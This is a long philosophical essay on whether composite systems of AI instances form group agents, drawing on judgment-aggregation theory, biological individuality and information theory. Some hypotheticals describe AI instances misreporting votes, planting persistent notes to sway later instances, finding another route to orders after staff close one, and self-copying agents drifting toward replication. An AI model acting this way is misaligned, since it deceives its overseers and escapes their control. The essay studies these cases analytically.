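- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition must depend only on which members accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

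"Rational" here also means three things, and they apply to the group's judgments as well as to each member's:

- Completeness: for every proposition in the set, accept either it or its negation.
- Consistency: never accept both.
- Deductive closure: accept every proposition in the set that follows from the ones already accepted.

The theorem states that no procedure can satisfy all of these conditions. The votes of A, B and C show why for a group of three. Anonymity and systematicity imply that only the number of supporters matters, so any two propositions with equally many supporters must get the same result. Two reviewers accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the negation of "P and Q", so the group must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept "P and Q", which contradicts the negation. If it accepts none, completeness requires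 it to accept "P and Q", but P follows from "P and Q" and the group has not accepted P.

Universal domain matters because it requires the procedure to handle this pattern of votes. The argument extends to larger odd-sized groups if we add members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, because each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions. In an even-sized group, the votes can split equally between "P and Q" and its negation, and the group must then accept both or neither.

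The premise script violates systematicity because it decides P and Q by counting votes but derives "P and Q" by logic, regardless of the reviewers' judgments on it. The conclusion script violates completeness because it rejects the purchase without reaching a judgment on the supplier or the price. It also violates systematicity, since a majority vote decides whether to buy but not the other two questions. A script that counted all three columns and kept every result would satisfy systematicity but violate deductive closure. The next orchestrator would receive a notes file recording that the supplier is reliable, the price is fair and the purchase is rejected.

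The company could also rely on the reviewers to agree more, which gives up universal domain. With an odd number of members, majority voting gives consistent results if the members can be placed in a line so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The group's judgments are then those of the member in the middle. A, B and C cannot be placed this way, because each is alone on one of the questions and would have to be at an end, and a line has only two ends. Three instances of one model may agree more often than three people would, which would make the paradox rarer, but agreement that comes from a shared blind spot does little to show that their judgments are right.

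The company could instead give up anonymity and let one instance decide. If the orchestrator settles every question, the system's judgments are just the orchestrator's, and there is little reason to attribute them to a further agent. Or the company could require more than a bare majority. For *k* propositions (counting each with its negation as one), a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. Here *k* is three, so each judgment needs more than two thirds of the votes, which in a panel of three means all of them. The system would then reach no judgment about the supplier, the price or the purchase.

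Voting on the premises is often the most practical of these methods, but someone has to decide which questions are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that people may disagree about this. An experienced buyer, for example, might be more certain that a deal is bad than of any particular reason why, and work backwards from that conclusion to reject the price or the supplier.

Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that List and Pettit's conditions neither describe how groups judge nor prescribe how they should. That may well be true of committees, whose members talk and change their minds before they vote. The objection matters less for the purchasing system, because its reviewers cannot confer and the script applies the same function to their answers every time. The system therefore fits the theorem's assumptions better than most committees do.

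### From the paradox to a distinct agent

So far this is a result about voting. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, uses the paradox to argue that groups with purposes have to become rational as groups, and that they thereby become subjects with intentions of their own. List's 2021 paper supplies an argument for taking such subjects to be real. Together, the two arguments run roughly as follows:

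1. A group that pursues purposes over time must make judgments on questions that bear on one another.
2. It needs these judgments to be consistent, or it cannot pursue its purposes effectively.
3. No procedure that satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity can guarantee judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
4. The group must therefore be ready to hold some judgments that most of its members, or even all of them, reject.
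5. So the group's judgment on a question does not reduce to its members' judgments on that same question.
6. The group acts on these judgments, and we cannot explain what it does without ascribing them to it.
7. If we have to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have provisional reason to think that it really has the property.
8. We therefore have provisional reason to think that the group is an agent in its own right.

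The opening premise also covers groups that decide related questions at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises in January to cut taxes, promises in June to spend more on defence, and has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Its earlier votes bear on the new one even though no single meeting considered all three. The notes file puts the purchasing system in a similar position. If the system records in March that a supplier is reliable and in June that a certain price is fair, those judgments bear on whether to accept an offer from that supplier at that price in September.

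List accepts that members' attitudes, under the group's structure, determine the group's attitudes. The group's judgments are irreducible only in the narrower sense that the relation is "holistic", meaning the group's attitude on one question may depend on what members think about others. Suppose B and C had both answered no to both questions. The reviewers' verdicts on buying would be the same as before, yes from A and no from B and C. But the premise script's output would change to no, because each premise would fail by two to one. So the verdicts on buying alone don't determine the system's decision.

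The reviewers' answers to the two questions and the counting rule still completely determine the outcome. The group is a distinct agent only if we also need its own judgments to explain what it does, and this looks doubtful for the purchasing system. Two reviewers trusted the supplier, two accepted the price, and the script buys when both counts reach two, so we can explain the purchase of the forty laptops without attributing a belief to the whole system. Such a belief might be needed to explain what a system does when it has hundreds of instances and a long memory, and nobody could follow the individual messages. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) asks when a group of language-model agents acts as if it were one agent with a coherent goal, though List regards success in interpreting something as an agent only as evidence that it is one.

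Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, objects to a similar step in the argument. Flanagan reconstructs the argument, finds an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine a group's intention, and rejects the conclusion that group agency is irreducible.

### Explaining the group by its members

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig thinks we can describe everything that groups do without any group agents. On Ludwig's analysis, "they built a boat" means that there was an event of building a boat and that each of them, and nobody else, was an agent of it. The sentence is about a group, but the only agents it requires are individuals. Companies need a further explanation, because when a company buys laptops, the shareholders don't all take part in the purchase. Ludwig says that a purchasing officer acts as a proxy, in a role that exists because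 people accept certain rules, so the purchase doesn't require a group agent either. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) connects this kind of individualism with philosophers of the 1960s and restates their view in later terms, as the claim that a collective may have "aggregated" agency but never "conglomerated" agency.

Ludwig can accept the impossibility theorem. If three human reviewers had agreed to abide by the premise count, that agreement would explain why B and C went along with a purchase they had voted against. His reduction is harder to apply to AI reviewers, because it is supposed to end in individual agents who accept rules, and these reviewers are probably not agents and never agreed to anything. The remaining individuals are the employee who asked for the laptops and the people who wrote the script and the prompts.

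That explanation seems about right for this purchase. The employee bought some laptops with an elaborate tool. The explanation would be less convincing if the system did things nobody had asked for. Suppose it began to favour one supplier without being told to, and found another way to place the orders when staff closed the usual one. Pointing to the employee and the engineers would not explain that pattern. Someone who rejected group agents would have to find an agent among the instances, and no single instance might fit.

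Moen (2023), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, gives a different reason for sticking to individuals. Members who care about the result vote strategically, so a group's judgments may reflect a struggle for control between them. In the example, C opposes the deal because of the supplier, but the premise script would approve it. C can block it by also calling the price unfair, despite believing it is fair. The price then fails by two to one, and the script rejects the deal. Anyone who took this result as the system's own opinion would think it had judged the price too high, although two of the three reviewers thought the price was fair.

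This objection applies only if members want particular outcomes. A reviewer that misreported its view of a price to block an order would be behaving in some ways like an agent, and it would be a mistake to keep treating it as a function that returns a vote. If the reviewers are such functions, Moen's reason for preferring individual agents to the group does not apply to them.

### Who keeps the judgments consistent

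Pettit says that groups with purposes resolve the paradox by imposing "the discipline of reason" at the collective level. In the purchasing system, an engineer imposed that discipline before the first order arrived. The reviewers do not detect when their majorities conflict, and the premise script cannot, because it never counts their verdicts on whether to buy. One could argue from this that the system is no more a rational agent than a ballot box is.

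The fact that an outsider wrote the rule can't be decisive, though. Courts follow procedures that legislatures wrote, and new directors inherit a company's charter from its founders. People didn't design the parts of their brains that keep their beliefs consistent. An outside designer also removes a difficulty that human groups face. Members seemingly need to be able to act as a group before they can adopt a procedure as a group, whereas an engineer can install one.

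The script's narrow scope counts more heavily against treating the purchasing system as an agent. The script guarantees only that the purchase decision follows from two premises. Suppose the notes file records that a supplier has delivered late five times, but two reviewers overlook the entry and call the supplier reliable. The order goes through, and because nothing in the system compares the verdict with the record, nobody reconsiders either of them. Consistency on one narrow matter isn't enough to conclude that the system has judgments of its own, just as we don't conclude that a pocket calculator has opinions about sums because it never contradicts itself about them.

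The company could add an auditor, an instance that checks each decision against the notes file and sends any that conflict with it back to the panel. This would strengthen the case for a group agent. One could object that the auditor is now keeping the system consistent, so it is the only candidate for agency. But lawyers and accountants do much the same for companies, and few people conclude that they are the company. The strength of the objection depends on whether the auditor defends the system's recorded commitments or its own views. If it would send back a conflicting decision even when it agreed with that decision, and if another instance could take over the job and defend the same commitments, then it is reasonable to see the auditor as working for something larger than itself.

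### Rovane and rational unity

The philosopher Carol Rovane instead draws the boundary of an agent by a commitment to overall rational unity. On her view, an agent is committed to resolving contradictions among its beliefs, ranking its aims, accepting the implications of what it thinks, and acting on the result. It will often fall short, but it has to treat its failures as mistakes to correct.

Such a commitment can extend across more than one human body. Rovane thinks that several people can form a single agent if they reason together as one for the sake of a project, and that one human being can contain more than one agent. List and Pettit more cautiously hold that people remain individual agents whatever groups they belong to. Rovane's view allows more possibilities for AI systems. For example, a single instance that negotiated for both buyer and seller, and kept each side's beliefs and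 aims separate, might contain two agents.

The criterion also separates disagreement from inconsistency. Two people who disagree about a price are not irrational for that reason alone, but one person who both accepts and rejects it has a conflict to resolve. The three reviewers are like the two people. When the script overrules B and C, nobody asks why they objected or tries to reconcile the answers. By Rovane's standard, the panel is therefore not one agent, even though the premise script keeps its final judgments consistent.

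The group of instances that solved OpenAI's fluid problem is harder to classify. A proof cannot contain a contradiction, so if two instances had reached incompatible results, the group would have had to settle which was wrong. This need for consistency pushed the group towards unity, at least within one project. But the need came from the task, and ten thousand separate agents working on the same proof could also have met it.

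Rovane's criterion is also difficult to apply from the outside, because language models can express a commitment without having it. Experiments in which models took on whatever identity their prompt assigned suggest that a single line in the prompt could get all three reviewers to say that they were one buyer and had to agree. It would be stronger evidence of commitment if they kept looking for a common answer even when this took longer, or when the script would have accepted a split vote.

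### List on AI systems and swarms

In 2021, List described group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on "social" hardware, meaning people organised in a certain way. On this view, agency can also run on biological hardware, as in animals, or electronic hardware, as in robots. List expected new technology to blur the boundaries between these types. List also noted that research on multi-agent systems typically focused more on how agents interact than on whether the whole system becomes an agent itself. List thought some of the weaker AI systems might be better viewed as advanced tools than as agents.

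List acknowledges a limit to the comparison. A company's attitudes depend on its members because the members make up the company, while the people who design and run an AI system usually only influence it from outside. List therefore gave no impossibility theorem for AI systems and their makers, and thought none was needed, since nobody would expect a system's attitudes to be a function of its makers' attitudes. A composite system has both kinds of relation. The reviewers and the script make up the purchasing system, so the theorem does apply to how its judgments depend on their votes. The engineer who wrote the script only influences the system from outside.

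Since then, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) has applied the theory to AI more directly, suggesting that AI agents with general abilities could form group agents in List and Pettit's sense. These group agents, such as fully automated corporations, might have beliefs and goals that differ from those of every agent inside them. Designers could build such groups on purpose, or the groups could emerge from a market in AI services as agents specialise and come to depend on each other. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open how far instances of one model, perhaps with different prompts, can be more intelligent together than separately.

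Franklin and Rachman (2026) interviewed List about AI swarms in *Q&A*, published that October. List said that the new AI agents are a new example of an old phenomenon, since group agents such as the Catholic Church were arguably the first artificial agents. In List's view, the law's experience with companies offers at least a template for AI, including for harms for which no individual can be held responsible. List also repeated that only suitably organised collectives qualify as agents.

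Franklin, who works on the safety of AI agents at Google DeepMind, asked whether recent systems showed early signs of group agency or were still collections of individual agents. List called the developments scary for society and fascinating to study, then discussed what groups gain by pooling their judgments. In the 1990s, the social-choice theorist Nicholas Miller used students' multiple-choice exams to construct an imaginary student who always gave the class's most common answer. This "plurality student" did much better than the real students did on average. Condorcet's jury theorem explains the effect. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. List and the economist Franz Dietrich have since studied which procedures work well for problems with many possible answers,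 and LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026) presents the results as relevant to groups of AI agents.

Pooling can make a group more accurate without making it an agent. The plurality student passed the exam, but it had no goal of passing and could not have signed up for another course. A swarm that solves a problem beyond any of its members may likewise be only a good way of combining answers. The purchasing system is slightly closer to being an agent because it keeps a record and acts on it, but its goal comes with each request and lasts only until the script closes the contexts. An automated company would fit List's conditions far better if it kept its plans while every instance in it changed, and revised those plans when they conflicted.

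## What biology counts as one individual

Theories of group agency usually begin with a group whose members are easy to list. Biologists often cannot start this way, because many living things, such as the aspen grove in Kulveit's comparison with AI, do not come in obvious units. Biologists have proposed many ways of deciding what counts as one individual, and some apply to composite systems better than others.

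### Why biologists have to count

Clarke (2010), in *The Problem of Biological Individuality*, argues that evolutionary theory requires counting individuals. Natural selection works through differences in how well individuals survive and reproduce, so measuring fitness means counting parents and offspring. Suppose one aspen sends up fifty new trunks from its roots while another produces five seedlings. Botanists call each trunk a ramet and the whole clone a genet. The first aspen has ten times as many offspring as the second if we count ramets, but none if we count genets, because it has only grown. A biologist who picks the wrong unit may predict that the wrong trait will spread.

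Other cases are hard for different reasons. Most ants in a colony never reproduce, and the entomologist William Morton Wheeler described the ant colony as an organism in 1911. The Portuguese man o' war looks like a single jellyfish, but biologists usually call it a colony, because its parts have their own nervous systems and correspond to whole animals in related species. A lichen consists of a fungus and a partner that photosynthesises, such as an alga. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals*, there is a case for counting one individual (the lichen), two (the partners) or three (all of them), depending on the purpose of the count.

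Clarke lists 13 criteria that biologists have proposed and tries some of them on cases like these:

| Criterion | Dog | Aspen grove | Honeybee colony | Man o' war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from a bottleneck | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Has separate reproductive parts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is continuous, with a boundary | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Has an immune response to outsiders | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
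| Is well adapted as a whole | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

Dogs pass every test for being a single individual, which helps explain why people rarely notice the problem of what counts as one in daily life. The man o' war also passes them all, although textbooks call it a colony.

Some of the disagreement arises because "individual" has two meanings. Evolutionary individuals are the units on which selection acts, while physiological individuals are living wholes whose parts work together. The Hawaiian bobtail squid and the bacteria inside it cooperate so closely that some biologists regard the pair as one organism. But the two do not reproduce as a unit, so the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith does not count the pair as an evolutionary individual.

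### Five criteria and their purposes

Under the criterion of genetic uniformity, parts form one individual only if they all have the same genes. Such parts share evolutionary interests. Even if a skin cell leaves no descendants, its genes can be passed on through the reproductive cells it supports, which carry copies of them. In 1992, biologists used this criterion to identify a fungus in Michigan as a single organism that covered 15 hectares and was 1,500 years old. A critic replied that the fungus was a population, because it had no clear boundary and had broken into pieces that did not function together.

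Physiological integration requires the parts to depend on one another and do different jobs. Most people probably mean this when they call something an organism, but Clarke points out that nearly everything is organised to some degree. A pit crew at a motor race is highly coordinated but isn't an organism, and an insect remains an organism even though it loses much of its internal organisation during metamorphosis. The philosopher Thomas Pradeu offers a more precise version, in which the organism includes whatever its immune system tolerates, which would make your gut bacteria part of you.

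A reproductive bottleneck is a stage at which the life cycle narrows to one cell or a few, such as a fertilised egg. It marks the start of a new generation. The cells of the new body are genetically alike because they all descend from the same cell. The bottleneck also lets development begin afresh, which Richard Dawkins considers necessary for complex adaptations to evolve. An aspen that spreads by runners skips this stage because a runner already has many cells.

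Many organisms are also divided into parts that reproduce and parts that do not. In a dog, only the cells that give rise to eggs or sperm can contribute to a puppy. The biologist Leo Buss argued that this division evolved in some lineages to stop cells from competing for a place in the next generation. Once the division is complete, neither kind of cell can succeed alone, and only the whole animal has fitness.

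The last criterion is the suppression of internal conflict. Honeybee workers sometimes lay eggs, and other workers eat these eggs. Biologists call such mechanisms policing. Bourke (2023) argues in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* that new kinds of individual could evolve stably only where something held conflict in check. Bodies made of cloned cells probably had little conflict at first. Insect colonies began as families, whose members are not genetically identical, and they had serious conflicts over matters such as who would replace the founding queen.

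Clarke's later work, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an evolutionary individual by the effects of two kinds of mechanism. Policing mechanisms limit selection among the parts, and demarcating mechanisms maintain or increase selection between wholes. No particular mechanism, not even a bottleneck, is essential if something else has the same effect. This makes the criteria easier to apply to AI systems, which have no cells or eggs but may have mechanisms with similar effects.

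### Degrees of individuality

Godfrey-Smith treats several of these criteria as matters of degree. He defines a collective reproducer as something that reproduces and whose parts can also reproduce, largely with their own resources. Animals are collective reproducers because their cells can divide. He rates collective reproducers on three scales:

- *B*, for bottleneck: how far the life cycle narrows between generations.
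- *G*, for germ line: how far reproduction is restricted to specialised parts.
- *I*, for integration: how much the parts divide labour, depend on one another and maintain a boundary with the outside.

A dog would score high on all three, and a herd of zebras would score low on all three. A honeybee colony would score high on *G* and fairly high on *I*, but lower on *B*, because new colonies do not start from a single cell.

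Simple reproducers, such as bacteria, are the smallest things that reproduce mainly using their own machinery. Scaffolded reproducers depend on machinery outside themselves, or reproduce only as part of something larger. A virus needs a host cell to copy it, and a gene needs the cell it belongs to. "Scaffolded" here refers to this dependence, not to program code, though in AI systems the code is often part of the outside machinery.

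In *Beyond society* (2009), the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann conclude that an organism requires high cooperation and low conflict among its parts. They discard most traditional criteria, so an organism need not be physically continuous, develop from a single cell, have separate reproductive parts or belong to one species. Its parts need not even be closely related. Cooperation and conflict can vary separately. A clone of aphids, for example, has little conflict, but its members hardly cooperate, so it is not an organism even though they are genetically identical.

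In the slides *What is an organism?*, Queller and Strassmann also divide unions into fraternal ones between similar parts, such as the cells of a body, and egalitarian ones between different parts, such as a cell's nucleus and its organelles. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* notes that their approach works regardless of how the parts inherit their traits. But *Contextual organismality* (2016) warns against assigning a group a fixed point on the two axes, since its levels of cooperation and conflict can change with circumstances.

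### Agents that keep themselves going

A lichen can be an individual without being much of an agent. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency. A system must define its own boundary (individuality), be an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings (interactional asymmetry), and regulate this activity by its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail (normativity). A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth is good for it, but the mother is the one acting. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person but serve no norm, so they are not actions.

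They express the asymmetry in three equations, where *S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its environment and *Q* is the set of conditions under which the two interact:

*dS/dt* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

*dE/dt* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

The first two equations are symmetrical because each side affects the other. In the third, which holds only for certain intervals, the system itself changes some of the conditions. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who slips fall in almost the same way, but the diver caused the change from standing to falling. Similarly, when the purchasing system places an order, it changes the terms on which the company and the supplier deal with each other.

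The individuality condition is harder for an AI system to meet. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of a desk, lamp, pen and computer, which form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. They think robots are often agents only in this loose sense. They argue that if every agent's boundary depended on an observer, each observer would need another to define its own boundary, and so on without end. But the regress would stop at any living observer, so the argument shows only that some agents must define their own boundaries. An AI system could still be an agent with a boundary that people had drawn for it.

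Their positive proposal, which is more useful, defines an individual as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. An agent is such a network that also adjusts its interactions with its environment in ways that help maintain itself. The network does not have to be alive, because the processes could be habits or social practices as well as chemical reactions.

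Under the enactive account of group agency, which builds on this definition, a group agent must actively sustain itself in the same way. At a university, teaching brings in students, administrators enrol them and pay the staff, and the staff teach. If any of these stopped, the others would soon fail. Two people who agree to paint a house are not a group agent, because one can carry on if the other is injured. If they start a painting business in which one finds customers and the other paints, they may become a group agent, since each job now depends on the other. The test does not depend on beliefs or desires, and the members need not know what the group is doing.

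Under this account, people who form a human chain to reach a struggling swimmer oddly qualify as a group agent for a few minutes, because each person depends on the others. List and Pettit deny that the chain is an agent because it has no single system of beliefs and desires. Mutual dependence therefore seems better suited to finding a system's boundaries than to showing that the system has goals.

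### Two systems compared

A second AI system helps show where the criteria diverge. Suppose a company sets up a composite system to translate documents. Customers pay into an account that the system controls, and it spends the money on servers and access to a model. When the queue grows too long, the system starts a copy of itself on a new server. The copy has its own account and starts with the original's code, standing prompt and notes. Each copy can edit its prompt and notes and start further copies. Simpler systems of this kind already exist. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes an earlier program that ran on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers check. The program paid for copies of itself by selling digital collectibles, and people's purchases served as its measure of fitness.

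| Criterion | Purchasing system | Translation system |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform parts | The weights are identical, but the prompts differ. | The weights are identical, but the prompts may drift apart. |
| Integration | It is high during an order, which needs a proposal and votes. | It is high within each copy and low between copies. |
| Bottleneck | There is none, because the system does not reproduce. | It is weak, because each copy inherits all the notes. |
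| Reproductive division | There is none. | There is none, because any copy can start another. |
| Control of conflict | A vote settles each order, but any reviewer can write in the notes. | Nothing stops the copies from competing for customers. |
| Self-maintenance | The company keeps the system running. | Each copy's earnings pay for its servers. |

All the copies of the translation system are one individual by the uniformity criterion, but each copy is a separate individual by integration and self-maintenance. Integration is a reason to count the purchasing system as one individual, at least while an order is under way, but self-maintenance is not. If staff removed the reviewers, the model's weights and the orchestrator's code would remain intact on a disk without the system doing anything to preserve them, much as a crystal persists. The laptops the system orders do help the company's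 employees earn the money that pays for the system. The company is therefore the self-maintaining individual, and the purchasing system is more like one of its organs.

There is another reason not to count the purchasing system by itself. In a footnote, Barandiaran and colleagues argue that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the agent's state, is an external constraint on the agent. The script's majority rule fits this description because it stays the same whether the last ten orders went well or badly, and only an engineer can change it.

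The translation system comes closer to sustaining itself, though it depends on the maker of its model. That dependence need not disqualify it, since plants depend on the sun, which is not part of them. It also doesn't matter much that an engineer could switch the system off, since a gardener can pull up a plant.

Suzuki has tried to build an AI agent that meets the individuality condition. The agent is a tiny neural network with 416 weights, which a program computes from a secret cryptographic key. At every step, the blockchain checks the network against a record made at the start and rejects it if the weights differ. This makes it hard for an impostor to pass as the agent, which would help anyone trying to establish which agent did what. In one extension, each step also costs the agent some money, and it can continue only while it has funds. The agent ran for 2.36 days, with two restarts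 from the host computer. But the design does not amount to self-maintenance, because the test covered spending and not earning, the network does not reproduce, and an operator can still halt it. The agent's identity also depends on checks by other computers, so in that respect it is closer to the workplace than to the bacterium.

### Identical parts with opposing aims

In biology, genetic uniformity matters because it aligns the parts' interests. A gene can spread when the body it is in helps other bodies that carry the same gene. The spread of a model's weights does not depend in the same way on its instances helping each other. When a buyer and a supplier negotiate through the same model, their instances have opposing aims, and the model will not spread any faster if the buyer gives way. A new prompt could also turn the same two instances into partners within seconds, much faster than circumstances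 change in any case biologists have to deal with.

Conversely, instances of models from different makers can work together without conflict, much as the nucleus and organelles of a cell do. Shared weights are therefore weak evidence of shared aims. Dependence on a common result would be better evidence, since the parts of an organism usually succeed or fail together. The reviewers barely meet this condition, because their model would keep running in thousands of other systems if the company abandoned its purchasing system.

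Copying in AI systems also differs from most biological reproduction. The scaffold starts each new instance, and people built the data centre and copied the weights to it. An instance is at most a scaffolded reproducer, which, like a virus, depends on outside machinery to be copied. Even the translation system, which decides when to copy itself, relies on rented servers and a model it cannot make.

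By analogy, a scaffolded agent would be something that carries a goal but needs outside machinery to pursue it. An example is a line in the purchasing system's notes file that reads "never buy from this firm, and copy this line into every new file". The line does nothing until an instance reads it, but then it can affect purchases and be copied into new files, even after every instance that first acted on it has gone. A person with a hammer is a poorer example, because people can find other tools and work out how to use them. The line cannot notice that the firm has improved or find another way to block an order, so it is probably better to treat it as part of an agent's goal than as an agent.

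Reliance on outside machinery may also be temporary. *Individuality Through Ecology* (2024) presents a theory of "ecological scaffolding", in which the environment gives groups of cells some properties of individuals before the cells evolve ways to produce those properties themselves. For example, if resources occur only in scattered patches, the group of cells on each patch can become a unit of selection. The cells may later alter their surroundings in ways that create the conditions holding them together. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) applies the theory to people and AI systems, which might one day replicate together as a single unit. A composite AI system might change in a similar way if it began to write and repair the code that joins its instances, which engineers had originally supplied.

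### Does natural selection tell us anything about goals?

A fair objection is that biologists devised most of these criteria to explain natural selection, so they may have no bearing on goals. A mule cannot reproduce, but it is as much an agent as a horse. A gene is an evolutionary individual on some accounts, but it doesn't represent anything or pursue goals. The objection holds for the bottleneck and the reproductive division, because a system can pursue a goal without having offspring. The purchasing system's lack of both is therefore weak evidence about whether it is one agent.

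According to Clarke, the biologists Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen think an organism's parts must not have evolved to benefit some smaller unit at the whole's expense. Otherwise the parts could have conflicting purposes, and the whole would lack the unity of design typical of organisms. Controlling internal conflict matters for goals too, because a system whose parts can each steer it towards a different result is unlikely to pursue any one result for long.

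This reply has limits, because a lack of conflict is evidence of unity only if the parts could have worked against each other. A heap of sand has no internal conflict, and neither do three reviewers that only return votes. Some conflict is also useful, and a company might have two instances argue for different suppliers because it expects the debate to produce a better decision. Conflict counts against unity when the losing side can continue it by other means, as when the outvoted reviewer described earlier used the notes file to turn later orchestrators against a supplier. If the script deleted notes that contradicted a vote, it would be doing roughly what worker bees do when they eat each other's eggs.

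The objection is much weaker for the translation system, because natural selection could occur there. Godfrey-Smith's conditions for it are that members of a population vary, that offspring inherit the differences, and that some differences lead to more offspring. The copies edit their prompts and pass the edits on. If one edit makes a copy quicker to start new copies, and these earn enough to cover their costs, that edit will tend to spread, even if no customer or engineer wanted it to. The copies would then compete, and the most common goals among them might be those that led to the most copying. The company could prevent this by creating a bottleneck, starting every copy from one short file that its staff had checked, which would discard the edits. It could also create a reproductive division by allowing only the original system to start copies. Either rule would make the copies more like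 the cells of one body.

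## Measuring whether the parts form a whole

Several of the biological criteria depend on how closely a system's parts work together, which biologists mostly judge case by case. Information theory offers a way to measure this. Ideally, someone could record what the parts of an AI system do and calculate from the records which parts belong together, without deciding in advance what an agent looks like.

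### Mutual information

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the price reviewer in the purchasing system approves half of all proposals. The uncertainty about its vote is one bit, the same as for a fair coin. If the supplier reviewer always votes the same way as the price reviewer, learning the supplier reviewer's vote removes the whole bit, and if the two votes are unrelated, it removes nothing. If they agree nine times in ten, learning the supplier reviewer's vote removes about 0.53 bits.

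In symbols, *I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*), where *H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and the bar means "given". For outcomes with probabilities *p*, entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Mutual information is the same in both directions and doesn't show what causes what. For example, the two reviewers might agree only because they read the same notes file.

### Individuals that predict their own future

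In *The information theory of individuality* (2020), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. An individual need not have a membrane, shared genes or the ability to reproduce. Individuality can come in degrees, occur at any level, and be nested, as cells are nested in bodies. They imagine visitors to another planet using this definition to find individuals while having little idea of what kind of life to expect.

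Let *S* be the present state of a candidate individual, *E* the present state of its environment, and *S′* the candidate's next state. What *S* and *E* together reveal about *S′* splits into two parts:

*I*(*S*,*E*;*S′*) = *I*(*S*;*S′*) + *I*(*E*;*S′*|*S*)

The first term on the right is what the candidate's own state reveals about its future. The other is what the environment adds for someone who already knows the candidate's state. This split credits the candidate with anything that both could have predicted. Crediting the environment first gives a different split with the same total:

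*I*(*S*,*E*;*S′*) = *I*(*E*;*S′*) + *I*(*S*;*S′*|*E*)

Krakauer and colleagues take three measures from these equations:

- Organismal individuality is *I*(*S*;*S′*). It is high for something that carries much of what shapes its future inside it, including information about its surroundings that it has inherited or learned.
- Colonial individuality is *I*(*S*;*S′*|*E*). It suits things such as microbes, which hold little information about their environment and regulate themselves through constant interaction with it.
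- Environmental determination is *I*(*E*;*S′*|*S*). It is high for a vortex that a temperature gradient produces in a fluid. If it is zero, the system is "informationally closed". The environment may still affect it, but only in ways that its own state already predicts.

Whether the purchasing system places an order tomorrow depends mainly on whether an employee asks for something, which can't be predicted from the system's present state. Its environmental determination is therefore high. The notes file by itself scores higher as an organism than the whole system does, because its contents today predict most of its contents tomorrow.

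Finding the boundary means trying different candidates. Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, points out that *n* variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways. The purchasing system has six parts (an orchestrator, three reviewers, a notes file and a script), so it can be divided in 62 ways. Krakauer and colleagues suggest moving parts from the environment into the system as long as this improves prediction.

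Neither organismal nor colonial individuality can fall when the system grows, so adding the supplier, the employee and the weather would leave the purchasing system's score the same or raise it. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot find exact boundaries without an added penalty for size. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter rule for simulated species: a group is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and if adding anything else would make it less predictable. Bourrat thinks the definition should include the resources needed for measurement and computation. On this account, we treat a collection as an individual when doing so reduces the resources needed for a particular prediction, or makes possible a prediction that would otherwise need more than we have.

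### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The two ways of splitting the total differ because *S* and *E* may contain some of the same information, and may together provide information that neither provides alone. Suppose two instances each output a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and neither affects the other. The system's next state is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

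If the first instance outputs 0, the next state is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the first bit alone shares no information with the next state. The same is true of the second bit. But the two bits together determine the next state, so the pair shares one full bit of information with it. Synergy is information that the parts carry jointly but none carries alone. Redundant information is available from either part, and unique information is available from only one.

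| Rule for the next state | First bit alone | Second bit alone | Both bits | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the bits differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |
| A copy of the first bit, when both bits are always equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| A copy of the first bit, when the bits are independent | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to the first |
| 1 only if both bits are 1, when the bits are independent | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | Mixed |

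Organismal and colonial individuality both include the information unique to the system, but organismal individuality adds the redundant information and colonial individuality adds the synergistic information, so the two measures can disagree completely. If a system's next state is the exclusive-or of its present state and a random bit from outside, it scores zero as an organism and one bit, the maximum, as a colony. An earlier version of the theory, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), gives exclusive-or as the standard example of a case where neither the system nor its environment alone predicts much.

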